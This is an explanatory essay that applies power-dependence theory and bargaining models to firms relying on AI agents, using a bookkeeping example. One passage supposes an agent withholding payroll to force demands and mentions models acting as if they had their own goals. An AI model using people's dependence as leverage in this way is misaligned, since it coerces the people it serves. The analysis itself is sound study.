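# Dependence on AI agents as a source of power

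## What dependence is and who gains power from it

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as paying a bill or filing a form, rather than only answering questions. People and firms who hand work to agents may come to need them, and whoever controls what others need has some power over them. Suppose a firm of forty people gives its bookkeeping to an agent. The agent enters the invoices, runs the payroll and prepares the tax return well enough that after a year the firm lets its three bookkeepers go. The agent still follows the managers' orders, but they can no longer manage without it, because wages fall due every month and nobody left at the firm knows how the accounts fit together. The provider, the company that runs the agent, can change it, raise its price or withdraw it.

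So the firm has become weaker even though it gives the orders. Explaining this requires a definition of power that does not equate it with giving orders.

### Power as the other side of dependence

In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Emerson (1962) described power as a property of the relation between two actors (persons or groups), and objected to treating it as a trait that some people have and others lack. He argued that calling someone powerful means little without saying over whom, since the same person may dominate one acquaintance and defer to another.

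Emerson based this relation on dependence. A's dependence on B rises with how much A wants the goals that B helps to bring about, and it falls with the availability of those goals elsewhere. The difficulty of going elsewhere also matters. An employee with other job offers depends less on the present employer, provided that taking one of them is easy. Emerson gave only the direction of each effect and left their exact combination to empirical work (bargaining theory offers ways of calculating it). The direction is enough for the bookkeeping case. By dismissing its bookkeepers, the firm removed its own alternative way of getting accurate books, so its dependence rose even though it wanted them no more than before.

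Power, on Emerson's definition, is the amount of resistance on B's part that A could overcome. Writing P for power and D for dependence, he set the two equal:

Pab = Dba
Pba = Dab

A's power over B equals B's dependence on A, and B's power over A equals A's dependence on B. The provider can therefore push the firm only as far as the firm depends on it for bookkeeping, but its demands can concern other things. Emerson gives the example of a man who depends on another for love and respect and lets himself be drawn into crime. A provider might likewise ask for access to customer data, or for a promise not to use a competitor's products.

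Power in this sense exists whether or not anyone uses it. It becomes visible only when A demands something that B would rather refuse, so a provider that has never raised its price may have as much power over the firm as one that has. "Neorepublican" political philosophers hold a similar view. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) explains, they believe a slaveholder who leaves the enslaved alone still dominates them, because he could interfere whenever he chose.

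The provider also depends on the firm, which pays its fee. Emerson therefore defined a power advantage as Pab minus Pba, or A's power over B minus B's power over A. If the firm's dependence on the provider is 5 and the provider's dependence on the firm is 1, the provider has an advantage of 4. If both figures are 5, the advantage is zero, yet each party can still make the other do a great deal. Emerson compared two casual friends with Leopold and Loeb, the Chicago students who committed a murder together in 1924. Both relationships may be balanced, but Leopold and Loeb had far more power over each other than the casual friends did.

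The philosopher Seth Lazar treats power as one-directional. *Automatic Authorities* (2024) describes a relation in which A can significantly affect B's interests, options, beliefs and desires "but not vice versa". *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) also treats power as one-way, but adds that its argument would change little without this restriction. Emerson's two-way definition seems to fit a firm and its provider better, because the firm's fee gives it some leverage, if only a little. A definition that ignores the fee cannot distinguish a small customer from a very large one.

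### Four balancing operations, and cost reduction

Emerson thought unbalanced relations were unstable because the stronger party is tempted to use its advantage and the weaker party then reacts. Each side's dependence is determined by how much it wants what the other provides and how available that is elsewhere, so exactly four changes can reduce the advantage. Emerson called these changes balancing operations.

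The weaker party can reduce its dependence by wanting less of what the other party provides. The firm might simplify its accounts, drop the weekly management reports, or close the foreign branch whose taxes only the agent can sort out. It can only cut back so far, because the law requires it to file a tax return and its staff expect to be paid.

The firm can also find other sources. It might keep one bookkeeper on part-time, run a second provider's agent alongside the first, or store its ledger in a format any accountant can open. Emerson's example was a town where home builders had only one lender and would all welcome another.

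Another operation makes the stronger party want more from the relation. Emerson observed that people in groups often do this by giving status, which is easy to give and which many recipients prize. The firm could offer itself as a showcase customer, or sign a larger contract so that the provider would lose more if the firm left. The firm may have nothing to offer the agent itself. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a long study led from Google DeepMind, points out that an assistant has no authentic will or emotions for a user to influence, and is immune to disappointment, anger and loss of respect. People who need each other ordinarily rely on these reactions to keep each other in line.

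Finally, the weaker party can cut off the stronger party's alternatives, usually by joining with others. A provider with ten thousand customers hardly needs any one of them, but if they negotiate a single contract, it can no longer reject one and turn to the next. Emerson read Marx's appeal to the workers of the world as a call for this operation. He distinguished it from a looser arrangement in which the weaker parties give each other alternatives. Customers who lend each other bookkeepers, for example, reduce the provider's power over them, rather than increasing their own power over it as they would by bargaining together.

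The theory does not predict which of the four will occur. Emerson said that this depends on the circumstances. He reported two supporting experiments, and researchers have since tested the theory in the laboratory, but these studies concerned people in groups.

A fifth response, which Emerson called cost reduction, leaves the imbalance unchanged. The weaker party changes its values so that complying hurts less. In his dated example from 1962, a young woman with strict morals badly wants to date, and a man who sees her occasionally makes advances. She could reduce his power by losing interest in dating and taking up a career. If she revised her morals instead, this demand would be easier to bear, but she would be just as exposed to his next one.

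Cost reduction might look like good sense to the firm. For example, the agent sorts expenses into categories that the managers find odd, and within a few months they think in those categories. The provider moves the monthly closing date, and the sales team rearranges its calendar and forgets that it minded. Emerson also counted improvements in plant efficiency as cost reduction, so the process need not be humiliating or even unwise. But an outsider cannot tell from complaints, or the lack of them, whether a contented customer has plenty of alternatives or has stopped noticing that it has none.

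### Reliance that is easy to end

How often a firm uses an agent is a poor guide to how much it depends on it. Suppose the firm had kept its bookkeepers but moved them to other work and let the agent do all the bookkeeping. It would use the agent every day but depend on it rather little, because the bookkeepers could take over again within a week. Another firm might use an agent once a year, for a customs filing that nobody else can prepare, and depend on it a great deal.

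Writers on AI define dependence in several ways. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (2019), a technical paper on groups of interacting agents, separates strong dependence, where A needs B, from weak dependence, where A is merely better off relying on B. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) places users of AI assistants on a scale from people for whom AI is one tool among many to people who have difficulty functioning without it. Gabriel and colleagues focus on how hard a relation is to leave. They call dependence material when leaving is materially costly, and emotional when parting is emotionally difficult or impossible.

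Gabriel and colleagues' example of material dependence is a blind or partially sighted person who decides not to register for a programme that helps people find their way around cities, because an AI assistant already does this. As with the bookkeepers, the user became dependent by giving up an alternative when it seemed unnecessary. They note that developers may create such situations unintentionally and later discontinue the product.

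### Three possible holders

Emerson's equation gives how much power the firm's dependence creates. It is usually clear who holds that power when both parties are human, but when the firm depends on an AI agent, there are at least three candidates: the agent, if it acts on aims of its own; the provider; and whoever can command the provider.

The provider of an agent most obviously gains power from people's dependence on it. Gabriel and colleagues say developers can make decisions that affect users' interests with little risk of comparable consequences to themselves. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, expect that if the companies that already dominate search, communication and commerce also control people's agents, they will tighten lock-in, take a larger cut of the transactions that pass through them and police users more assertively. This forecast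 is based on the companies' incentives and does not require the agent to misbehave. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the more general point that AI can shift power between people and institutions even when it works exactly as its operators intend.

The provider's owners control it, and in some cases a government can also give it orders. Lazar cites the change of leadership at Twitter in 2022 as proof that a platform's intentions can change along with its ownership. Users depended on the platform as much after the sale as before, but a new owner now benefited from that dependence. Control over an AI provider may also extend further down the organization than it would in an ordinary company. *Extreme power concentration*, a forum essay, argues that rulers have historically needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers who could refuse and officials who could stall, and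 that AI agents could be far more loyal. If so, fewer people who might object would be involved in carrying out an order to put pressure on the dependent firm.

Still, Emerson remarked that power relations are often intransitive: X may dominate Y, and Y may dominate Z, without X having power over Z. A shareholder who can dismiss the provider's chief executive may not be able to stop one customer's payroll. To have power over that customer, a person must be able to control the particular thing the customer needs.

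That person may even work inside the firm. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) borrows the sociologist Max Weber's distinction between a formal right to command and the likelihood that others will obey, and argues that with agents, the gap between the two depends on whoever designs and configures them. In the bookkeeping case, this could be a junior operations manager who wrote the agent's instructions and so decides which suppliers get paid first, regardless of who formally has that authority.

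### Whether an AI system can hold power

Whether the agent itself belongs on the list is in dispute. Lazar argues that AI systems can have power. If an automated system brings about a change that would count as an exercise of power by a person, then on the face of it the system has exercised power. He grants that a system applying someone else's rules may be only a tool, and the power then lies with the people who put it in place. But a system may instead have learned its behaviour, and may work at a speed and scale that its makers cannot effectively control. His rough test has three conditions: A can substantially affect B, A could do otherwise, and no other agent has effective control of A. He considers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude "pretty clear cases". The test does not require A to be conscious or morally responsible.

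According to the opposing view, only people and organised groups of people can hold power. The best-developed form of this view concerns domination, which is narrower than power because it covers only unconstrained and unjust power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neorepublicans hold that only agents can dominate, where an agent is something with a general ability to act intentionally on its beliefs and desires. Systems and institutions can be sources of power for agents but cannot hold it themselves. The encyclopedia describes a hard case for this view, in which algorithmic supervisors assign warehouse and delivery workers their workloads, cut their paid hours and sometimes dismiss them, and the workers have no way to contest the result. A neorepublican would presumably reply that the company dominates the workers through the algorithm. Maas, in *Freedom in the Digital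 Age*, likewise identifies the developers of AI systems, for instance in healthcare, as the ones who dominate the people subject to those systems.

Two other works make it harder to defend the simple view that AI cannot hold power because only agents can. In *Computational Authority in Platform Society*, Airoldi (2023) reports a growing literature in which machine-learning systems act in ways that do not mechanically reflect their developers' intentions. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2026) write that AI increasingly draws on systems' capacity for some degree of agency, meaning acting upon the world and upon or with other agents. This is less than acting on beliefs and desires, so it does not settle whether AI can hold power, but limiting power to agents no longer excludes AI by definition.

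Lazar's verdict depends on what he means by effective control. It holds if he means steering particular outputs, since nobody at a provider approves each reply that a chatbot gives. But if he means being able to retrain the system, restrict it or switch it off, providers mostly have that control, and by his own test the power is theirs. Some of his other remarks fit this second reading better, such as his claim that OpenAI's restrictions on its models amount to using the models to govern users.

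His argument also does not fully carry over to the bookkeeping case. A chatbot influences its users largely by shaping what they believe, whereas power from dependence requires the ability to make one's help conditional. A well has no power over the village that depends on it because it cannot demand anything, though its owner can. The bookkeeping agent would hold this kind of power only if it could, without the provider's approval, withhold the payroll until the firm gave in to a demand. An agent that never bargains on its own behalf is closer to the well, however much the firm needs it. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* describes how language models tend to act as though they had goals of their own, which is a reason to investigate whether the agent could hold such power.

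### Persuasion and secrets

An agent or a provider can also influence people who do not depend on it. Lazar says one party can shape another's conduct by directly affecting its interests, altering its options, or changing its beliefs and desires. Persuasion uses the third route. If the agent convinces the finance manager that a certain lease belongs under liabilities, he no longer resists classifying it that way. If the provider instead tells him that the payroll will stop on Friday unless he accepts new terms, he still objects to the terms but signs anyway.

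One way to tell them apart is to imagine that an equally good substitute appears tomorrow and costs nothing to adopt. The provider's threat would then have no force, but the manager's opinion about the lease would stay the same. The two can also mix, most obviously when someone persuades the firm that no substitute exists. The firm may then believe it is more dependent than it really is, and that belief will still make it give way.

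Possession of secrets fails the same test for a different reason. The agent has read every invoice, and suppose some of them record cash payments that the firm never declared. Anyone who can get at those records can threaten to disclose them, even after the firm moves to another provider. One could stretch Emerson's terms to cover this by saying that the firm depends on that person's silence and can't get it anywhere else. Emerson probably wouldn't have objected, since he claimed that his notion of dependence covered most if not all of the forms of power on a well-known list of the time. But the remedies differ, because a spare bookkeeper protects the firm if a provider stops working but can't keep a provider from disclosing the firm's secrets.

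Records can give a provider power even when they contain nothing shameful or secret. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (Dorri and Zwick, 2025) considers a customer who contests a decision, such as a refused loan, and finds the provider quoting from archived conversations of which the customer has no comparable record. Both took part in the conversations, but only the provider can look up what was said. Dorri and Zwick treat this as a source of power in its own right and list dependence among the mechanisms through which it works. If the provider holds the only full history of the firm's accounts, the firm is at a disadvantage in any dispute about the past and will also find it harder to leave. Keeping its own complete copy would help the firm with both problems, but the provider would still have its records.

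## Theory: how much influence a given dependence yields

Emerson's equation of power with dependence shows which way power shifts when a firm loses its alternatives, but not how far. Bargaining theory quantifies the shift by predicting what two parties will agree on from what each would have without an agreement. The predictions depend on assumptions about how people bargain, some of which affect the results considerably.

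### An equal split of the gain

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can both gain by cooperating but must agree on the terms. He assumed that they are rational, equally good at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. He then listed conditions that their agreement should meet. No other available agreement may be better for both. If their positions are alike, they should gain equally. If they would choose one agreement from a set of options, they should still choose it when some of the other options are removed. Nash proved that only one rule meets these conditions. The two people choose the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains, with each person's gain measured from what they would have without an agreement.

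Suppose the agent's bookkeeping is worth 100 a year to the firm and costs the provider nothing to supply. The firm still has its bookkeepers, whose work would be worth 70 a year after wages. If the firm pays a price p, it keeps 100 − p, which is 30 − p more than it would have without the provider, and the provider gains p. Nash's rule picks the price that maximizes the product of the two gains, (30 − p) × p. This product peaks at 225 when the price is 15, and is 200 at a price of 10 or 20. When the two sides bargain over money, Nash's rule always splits the gain from dealing equally. Here the gain is 100 − 70 = 30, so each side gets 15.

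Then the firm lets the bookkeepers go. It would now have to find and train new ones, so its alternative is worth only 20. The gain from dealing rises to 80, and the price of the same service, which is half the gain, rises from 15 to 40.

A competitor lowers the price a provider can charge, but the cost of switching keeps that price above zero. Suppose a rival offers an equally good agent for free, and moving to it would cost the firm 25. The firm's alternative is then worth 100 − 25 = 75, the gain from staying is 25, and the price is half of that gain, 12.5.

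In the final case there is no rival, but the provider would lose 20 if this customer left, perhaps because other customers would notice. Without a deal, the firm has 20 and the provider has −20, for a total of zero. With a deal, they have 100 between them, so each gains 50. The firm ends up with 20 + 50 = 70, so it pays 30, and the provider ends up with −20 + 50 = 30. The provider's need for the customer lowers the price from 40 to 30.

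All four prices follow from one formula:

price = (firm's loss without a deal − provider's loss without a deal) / 2

Neither loss includes the payment itself. In the last case, the firm would lose 80 and the provider 20, and half the difference is 30. If we measure dependence by these losses, the difference between them is what Emerson called the power advantage, and the weaker party pays half of it.

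"Price" can stand for any concession. Nash measured goods by their money equivalent, the sum that a person would find just as desirable. Suppose the managers would pay 25 to keep the provider from using their customer data. A provider that could raise its price from 15 to 40 could instead leave it at 15 and ask for the data. The firm would be as badly off as if it paid 40, but anyone who looked only at prices would miss the loss.

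### Which alternatives count

Nash's rule needs a figure for what each side has "without a deal", which can mean either what a party lives on while the dispute lasts or what it gets after walking out for good. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) surveys models in which the two sides take turns making offers and delay leaves them worse off. In these models the split starts from what each side has during the dispute. An option that a party can take only by walking out makes no difference unless it is worth more than the share the party would get by staying. In that case the party gets exactly what the option is worth, and the other side keeps the rest.

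Suppose no bookkeeping gets done during a dispute and the provider earns nothing from the firm either. They would split the whole 100 equally, and the price would be 50. An alternative worth 20 does not help the firm, since it already keeps 50. With an alternative worth 70, the firm pays 30, because it would leave at any higher price. If the firm still employs bookkeepers who can do the work during the dispute, it has the 70 even before reaching a deal, so only the remaining 30 is split and the price is 15. The firm therefore pays the provider less if it keeps its bookkeepers than if it lets them go, even if they would come back when asked.

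Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, compared the two ways of predicting a deal and found that treating outside options as a floor did well against the common practice of splitting the gain over those options. Nash's rule still holds if one picks the right starting point. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, showed that alternating offers lead to Nash's result as the pressure for a quick settlement becomes negligible.

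Many customers of AI companies click to accept a page of terms rather than bargain in either way. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein note that in models where only one side makes offers, that side has all the bargaining power. A provider that sets the terms could therefore take the entire gain, which would be 80 with the bookkeepers gone. But it would have to know the firm's alternative, and a single price list for ten thousand customers cannot fit each of them.

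| The firm's situation | Price if the alternative is available during the dispute | Price if the firm must leave to use it | Price if the provider dictates terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers kept (alternative worth 70) | 15 | 30 | 30 |
| Bookkeepers gone (alternative worth 20) | 40 | 50 | 80 |
| Free rival, 25 to switch (alternative worth 75) | 12.5 | 25 | 25 |
| Bookkeepers gone, provider would lose 20 | 30 | 50 | 80 |

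In the middle column the provider's loss of 20 has no effect, because the provider would suffer it only if the firm actually left. Dismissing the bookkeepers raises the price in all three columns, but the increase ranges from 20 to 50.

In alternating-offer models, the side that minds delay less also gets more. A provider with thousands of other customers can wait longer than a firm with wages due on Friday. If the firm discounts the future three times as steeply as the provider, the provider takes three quarters of the gain. With the bookkeepers gone and the firm's alternative during the dispute worth 20, the price would be 60 instead of 40.

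*Power Dynamics in Negotiation* (Kim, Pinkley and Fragale, 2005) gives another reason to doubt the equal split. In studies, human negotiators did not accept less than their alternative. But once an offer beat the alternative, a threat to leave was no longer believable, and they tended to divide the rest according to what each had brought to the deal.

Kim and his co-authors used this finding to argue against an older formula, in which dependence is the value of the relation divided by the value of the alternative. For example, negotiator A might value the relation at 110 points and the alternative at 100, while negotiator B values them at 220 and 200. Both ratios are 1.1, so the older formula implies that A and B are equally powerful and should each take 165 of the 330 points. B would refuse, since B can get 200 elsewhere. Kim and his co-authors' own formula gives A 120 and B 210, while Nash's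 equal split of the surplus gives them 115 and 215. Both approaches first give A and B the value of their alternatives, 300 points in total, and differ only in how they divide the remaining 30.

### Hold-up

The firm's needs and alternatives depend partly on what it spends before it bargains. Suppose the managers could rebuild their ordering system around the agent's data formats. This would cost 30, payable in advance, and would raise the value of the agent's service for the coming year from 100 to 140. The new system would be useless with any other provider. Together, the firm and the provider would gain 10, the added value of 40 minus the cost of 30.

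The firm would lose money if it made this investment on its own. It no longer has bookkeepers, so its alternative is still 20, and the gain from dealing rises from 80 to 120. The price therefore rises from 40 to 60. After paying it, the firm keeps 80 instead of 60, so it has spent 30 to gain 20. By the time the firm bargains, the 30 is gone whether or not it makes a deal, so the provider can take half of what the investment yields without having paid for any of it. The firm would also lose more if bargaining failed, 120 rather than 80. A manager who foresees this will leave the ordering system as it is, and neither side will get the improvement.

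Economists call this hold-up. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, analysed it in terms of quasi-rents, which are what an asset earns in its present use beyond what it could earn in its next best one. The rebuilt ordering system has no other use, so everything it earns is a quasi-rent that the provider can try to capture. Klein (1988), in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership*, described this work as an extension of Ronald Coase's article on the nature of the firm.

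The remedies in the 1978 paper include merging the two companies, joint ownership and long-term contracts. Merging protects against the risk that one company cancels the contract. The paper assumes that as assets become more specialised, the cost of contracting rises faster than the cost of merging, so mergers should become more attractive.

A firm of forty people cannot buy its AI provider, so it has to rely on contracts. If it gets the price fixed at 40 before it rebuilds the ordering system, it keeps all 40 of added value and comes out 10 ahead. The provider could still slow down its support or change what the agent does. The economist Oliver Williamson stressed how hard it is to write a contract that foresees everything. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart concluded from this that whoever owns an asset decides how to use it in cases the contract doesn't cover, and so has a stronger position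 in later bargaining and more reason to invest. By this argument, the firm should care who owns the ledger, the agent's instructions and the software that connects the agent to its bank.

Dismissing the bookkeepers has much the same effect as rebuilding the ordering system, except that the firm gives up an alternative instead of buying something. If the firm could keep them available by paying a retainer in advance, the price in the equal-split example would stay at 15 rather than 40, so a retainer of up to 25 a year would pay for itself. Managers who assume the price will stay at 15 anyway will see only the savings from not paying the retainer.

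The provider can also be the victim if it builds special software for one very large customer, because that customer can then ask for a discount. The argument does not depend on the parties being human, and researchers have since put AI agents in the same position.

### Networks of dependence

Nash's two bargainers already know that they need each other. Cristiano Castelfranchi and his colleagues studied how to tell who needs whom among artificial agents. *Dependence Relations among Autonomous Agents* (Castelfranchi, Miceli and Cesta, 1992) proposed a computational theory of this. The theory predicts that an agent that depends on another will want to influence it, and that the other will have the power to influence the dependent agent.

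*Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 2022) extended the theory to groups of humans and machines. It defines a party as having the power to do a task if its skills and resources give it a chance of success above some high threshold, and as lacking that power if the chance is below a low one. A depends on B for a task when A lacks the power to do it and B has that power, at the same time and in the same circumstances. For example, a firm may depend on a provider for the payroll at the end of the month but not for a letter to the bank. That dependence may end next year, once a new employee has learned the work.

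Falcone and Castelfranchi's definition also covers cases in which A could manage alone, but less conveniently. By that standard the firm depended on the provider even when it still had its bookkeepers. They leave the degree of dependence for later work, so their theory cannot distinguish the firm that pays 15 from the one that pays 40. It adds to the bargaining calculation by identifying the other parties and the forms that need can take.

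When two parties need each other for different goals, Falcone and Castelfranchi call their dependence reciprocal. The firm wants its books done and the provider wants its fee. Each would be content to get what it wants and give nothing back, so they bargain over an exchange. Dependence is mutual when both need each other for the same goal. Suppose the firm and the provider bid together for a government contract that neither could win alone. Neither can gain by holding back its share of the work or doing it badly, because its own bid would fail, so threatening to do so would be foolish. They may still argue over how to divide the proceeds.

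In this theory, a firm is also better off needing any one of several providers than needing all of them. If two providers offer equally good agents at no charge and switching costs nothing, the firm's alternative to either one is worth the full 100, so neither can charge anything. Suppose instead that one company's agent calculates the wages, another company's agent pays them through the bank, and the payroll needs both. Either company can then stop the payroll on its own. If the three parties divided the gain of 80 equally, the firm would pay about 53 in all and keep about 47, compared with 60 when it dealt with a single provider. A firm that divides its work among many suppliers to avoid relying on one may therefore end up relying on all of them.

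The figure of 53 is less certain than the earlier prices. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein describe a three-player example, due to Avner Shaked, in which any division can be an equilibrium if the players are patient enough.

Falcone and Castelfranchi also give a rough measure of how well placed someone is to negotiate. They count the parties who can do the task and need something in return, giving less weight to those with many other requests. A capable accountant with no other clients counts for up to 1, and one with three other clients for up to 1/4. A provider with 9,999 other customers would count for at most 1/10,000. They justify this weighting by saying that someone with many requests has less time for each, which is true of accountants but much less true of software that can serve thousands of customers at once. A better reason to give the provider a low weight is that it hardly needs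 this particular customer.

These ideas developed largely apart from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice to which Nash's work belongs. In *Dependence in games and dependence games*, Grossi and Turrini (2011) complained that many researchers treated the two as rivals, and tried to join them. They defined one player as depending on another for an outcome if, in that outcome, the other does what the first would choose for it. When the provider does the books and the firm pays the fee, each does what the other would choose for it, so each depends on the other. They then studied games in which a group can bring about an outcome only if its members depend on each other in this reciprocal way.

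### False beliefs about need

People bargain according to what they think they need. Falcone and Castelfranchi therefore distinguish objective dependence, which exists whether or not anyone knows about it, from believed dependence. People decide whom to approach and what to accept based on their beliefs, but objective dependence determines whether the arrangement works in the end.

Suppose someone in the firm's sales department used to be a bookkeeper and could run the accounts again within a day. The firm's alternative is then worth 70. The managers do not know about her past, so they value the alternative at 20 and pay the provider 40. They would have paid 15 if they had known. The difference of 25 comes from the managers' false belief, and the provider gets it whether or not it shares that belief. Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that an actor does not really have a power it does not know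 about, since it cannot decide to use it.

The opposite mistake, overrating the alternative, can cost more. Suppose managers are sure they could get by with their old spreadsheets, and value that alternative at 70 when it is worth 20. The provider, which has a better idea of the accounts, asks for 40. The managers refuse to pay more than 30 because they think they would be better off alone above that price. They leave, and discover their mistake on payday. They now have 20 instead of the 60 a deal would have left them, and the provider has lost its 40. If the provider had shared their mistake, it would have settled for 15, and the firm would have paid that low price for as long as nobody tested the spreadsheets.

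Both errors come from misjudging someone's abilities. A party can be wrong about its own, like the managers with their spreadsheets, or about the other side's, as when a firm wrongly believes that an agent can handle foreign taxes. The provider then has influence even though it could not deliver what the firm thinks it needs.

Since beliefs matter, someone can gain influence by changing them. Falcone and Castelfranchi list several ways to gain influence: taking away another party's resource or skill, persuading it that the resource is gone, awakening a new want that it cannot satisfy alone, casting doubt on competitors, and advertising one's own abilities. A provider might warn the firm that other products misread its old ledger, or add a weekly cash forecast that nobody asked for and that the managers soon feel they cannot do without. If they start to plan around the forecast, the need becomes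 real, so a change in beliefs or wants can also change objective dependence.

An AI agent may affect these beliefs more than most suppliers' products do, because the managers are likely to ask it questions. If the finance manager asks it whether another product could read the ledger, its answer directly affects his estimate of how much the firm needs the agent.

The provider can also learn about the firm's alternatives. Kim and his co-authors mention that negotiators are often instructed not to reveal their alternatives. A firm whose agent runs the payroll can hardly hide them from a provider that can read the data, because the three bookkeepers are no longer on the payroll. The provider then knows what the firm would lose by leaving, while the firm has to guess what the provider would lose. Kim and his co-authors suggest that people who think highly of what the other side offers tend to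 assume that others want it too, and so credit the other side with better alternatives than it may have. On this view, managers who admire the agent would overestimate how easily the provider could do without their firm. Kim and his co-authors present this bias as a proposition for testing, with support from research on related biases.

Falcone and Castelfranchi offer a conceptual scheme, which they planned to simulate, but no data. They assume that the artificial agents can form views about what others believe and want. If a machine lacked this ability, others could still depend on it, but it could not reason about their dependence.

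### Dependence that grows after delegation

The firm's dependence may grow even if it dismisses nobody and no rival disappears. Dorri and Zwick explain how memory could cause this. They define "memory power asymmetry" as an imbalance in which one side of a relationship can record, keep, retrieve and connect their shared history far better than the other, and can choose which parts of it to use. The imbalance exists even if the provider never exploits it and respects every privacy rule.

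They divide the advantage into four dimensions: persistence (how long the records last), accuracy (how faithful they are), accessibility (how easily someone can find the relevant episode), and integration (how far the records connect different times and subjects). People forget most routine conversations within days or weeks, whereas AI systems commonly keep logs, and somebody has to build in forgetting. The gap between the two sides therefore widens with each month of use.

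In the bookkeeping firm, the agent might learn the chart of accounts in the first month. By the end of the year it has records of which supplier always sends invoices twice, why the managers wrote off a debt in March, and what they promised the tax inspector. Nobody writes these things down any more, because asking the agent is quicker. Each time the managers ask, they save a few minutes, but their own knowledge of the accounts becomes a little more out of date. Dorri and Zwick point out that this need is mainly one-sided. The managers increasingly cannot carry on without the agent's memory, though it can carry on without theirs.

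If a firm cannot take its history to a new provider, it has to start again from nothing. Suppose that losing two years' history raises the cost of switching to the free rival from 25 to 45. The value of the firm's alternative falls from 75 to 55, and the price rises from 12.5 to 22.5, even though the rival is as good as before and still free. Because the firm has made no single decision that it could regret, this kind of dependence is easier to miss than a dismissal.

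Dorri and Zwick identify two other things that make leaving harder: breadth and lost confidence. An assistant that handles a person's work, health and money becomes central to all their planning, so replacing it disrupts everything at once. People who keep asking the assistant what they decided last time may also conclude that they could not manage without it. If they are wrong, this increases their believed dependence without changing their objective dependence, but the conclusion may become true as they lose practice.

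Some of the power that Dorri and Zwick describe does not rest on dependence. A provider with long records of a customer can bring up a past episode when it will sway the customer, or learn when the customer is easiest to influence, even if the customer has plenty of alternatives. But the records can also affect the terms that a dependent customer gets. Dorri and Zwick mention the risk that firms will set prices according to what they infer each customer is willing to pay, which would remove the protection that a common price list gives to the most dependent customers.

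The memory that makes a firm dependent on the agent also makes the agent useful. A firm that made it forget everything each month would be more independent but would have worse bookkeeping. Dorri and Zwick expect well-being to rise with a moderate memory advantage and to fall only beyond some point. They also expect switching costs to grow less where customers can take their history to another provider. In the example, a complete and readable export would bring the switching cost back towards 25.

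No data support these claims yet. Dorri and Zwick present propositions and suggest ways to test them, such as comparing people whose assistant keeps conversations for 30 days with people whose assistant keeps them for two years. The claim about switching costs is the easiest to accept, since it follows from the conversation history being useful and hard to move. Experiments are needed to find out how fast people lose confidence in their own memory and whether they regain it.

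### When dependence yields no influence

One party can depend heavily on another without giving it any influence. Dependence yields influence only if the stronger party wants something and can withhold what the weaker party needs, and the weaker party believes it would do so.

Sometimes the stronger party cannot withhold the agent. If the firm runs a copy on its own computers and needs no further permission or updates, the agent's maker cannot stop the payroll. Even if the firm cannot do without the agent, it keeps the full 100 in a dispute with the maker, so the bargaining price is zero. A law or an enforceable contract that obliges the provider to continue the service has a similar effect while it lasts. The protection covers only what the provider cannot do, so a provider that must keep the agent running but may decide how well it runs still has something to bargain with.

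A threat may also fail because nobody believes it. A provider that cuts the firm off loses its fee, so the managers may suspect it is bluffing. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein note that an opponent can dismiss a threat unless carrying it out would be in the threatener's interest. They share the economist Thomas Schelling's doubts about how often people can bind themselves to a final offer.

A provider can nevertheless have reasons to carry out its threat. If it lets one customer off, others may hear of it and refuse to pay as well. It may also have set up its billing system to suspend any account 14 days after a missed payment, in which case this firm's payroll stops unless someone intervenes. The provider can override such a system, so it isn't a binding commitment, but it makes the threat easier to believe.

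Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to threats. Each side binds itself to what it will do if the talks fail, and then they bargain. Suppose the provider can bind itself to delete the firm's ledger, which would reduce the firm's alternative from 20 to nothing. The gain from dealing is now 100, and the price rises from 40 to 50. If the firm can also bind itself to a public complaint that would cost the provider 20, the price returns to 40. Neither side carries out its threat if they agree, but both threats affect the price. If the provider could not bind itself, the firm would have to consider whether the provider would really delete the records of a customer who had already left, since it would gain nothing by doing so.

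Finally, the stronger party may want nothing from the weaker one. Thousands of firms may rely on the volunteers who maintain a free bookkeeping program, which gives the volunteers power in Emerson's sense. But they exert no influence as long as they make no demands. This can change if they run out of money or hand the project to someone else. Likewise, an AI agent with no aims beyond its assigned work has nothing to ask for, even if the people who control it do.

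The stronger party's indifference also has a drawback for the weaker party. In Falcone and Castelfranchi's account, one of the main reasons anyone does a task for another is to get something they need in return. A provider that wants the firm's fee has a reason to keep the payroll running and listen to complaints. Volunteers who want nothing from the firm cannot gain anything from its dependence, but if they lose interest and decide to shut the program down, the firm has nothing to offer that would persuade them to keep it running.

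## Studies of human groups: exchange experiments and indispensable subordinates

Bargaining theory predicts that people with poor alternatives will accept worse terms. Since the 1970s, sociologists have tested this by having volunteers trade in laboratories. Other researchers found subordinates in factories, hospitals and offices who had gained power over their superiors because nobody else could do their work. An AI agent that has taken over a firm's bookkeeping resembles such a subordinate in some ways but not in others.

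### Trading in a network

In one of the first experiments, reported in *Power, Equity and Commitment in Exchange Networks* (1978), Karen Cook and Emerson had people bargain in groups of four. Everyone could negotiate with the other three but close only one deal per round. In some groups, all deals were equally valuable. In others, deals with one central person were worth more than deals among the other three. In *Social Exchange Networks* (2016), a review of such experiments, Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel point out that everyone had the same number of possible partners, so the central person's advantage came only from the value of the deals.

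To see why this is an advantage, suppose that a deal with the central person yields 24 points to divide, and a deal between any two of the others yields 8. Two of the others who split their 8 points evenly get 4 each, so any of them would rather take 5 from the central person, who keeps 19. If one holds out for more, the central person can turn to the other two.

The results supported the theory. In groups where all deals were equally valuable, differences in profit became very small as the rounds went on. In the other groups, the central person continued to earn more.

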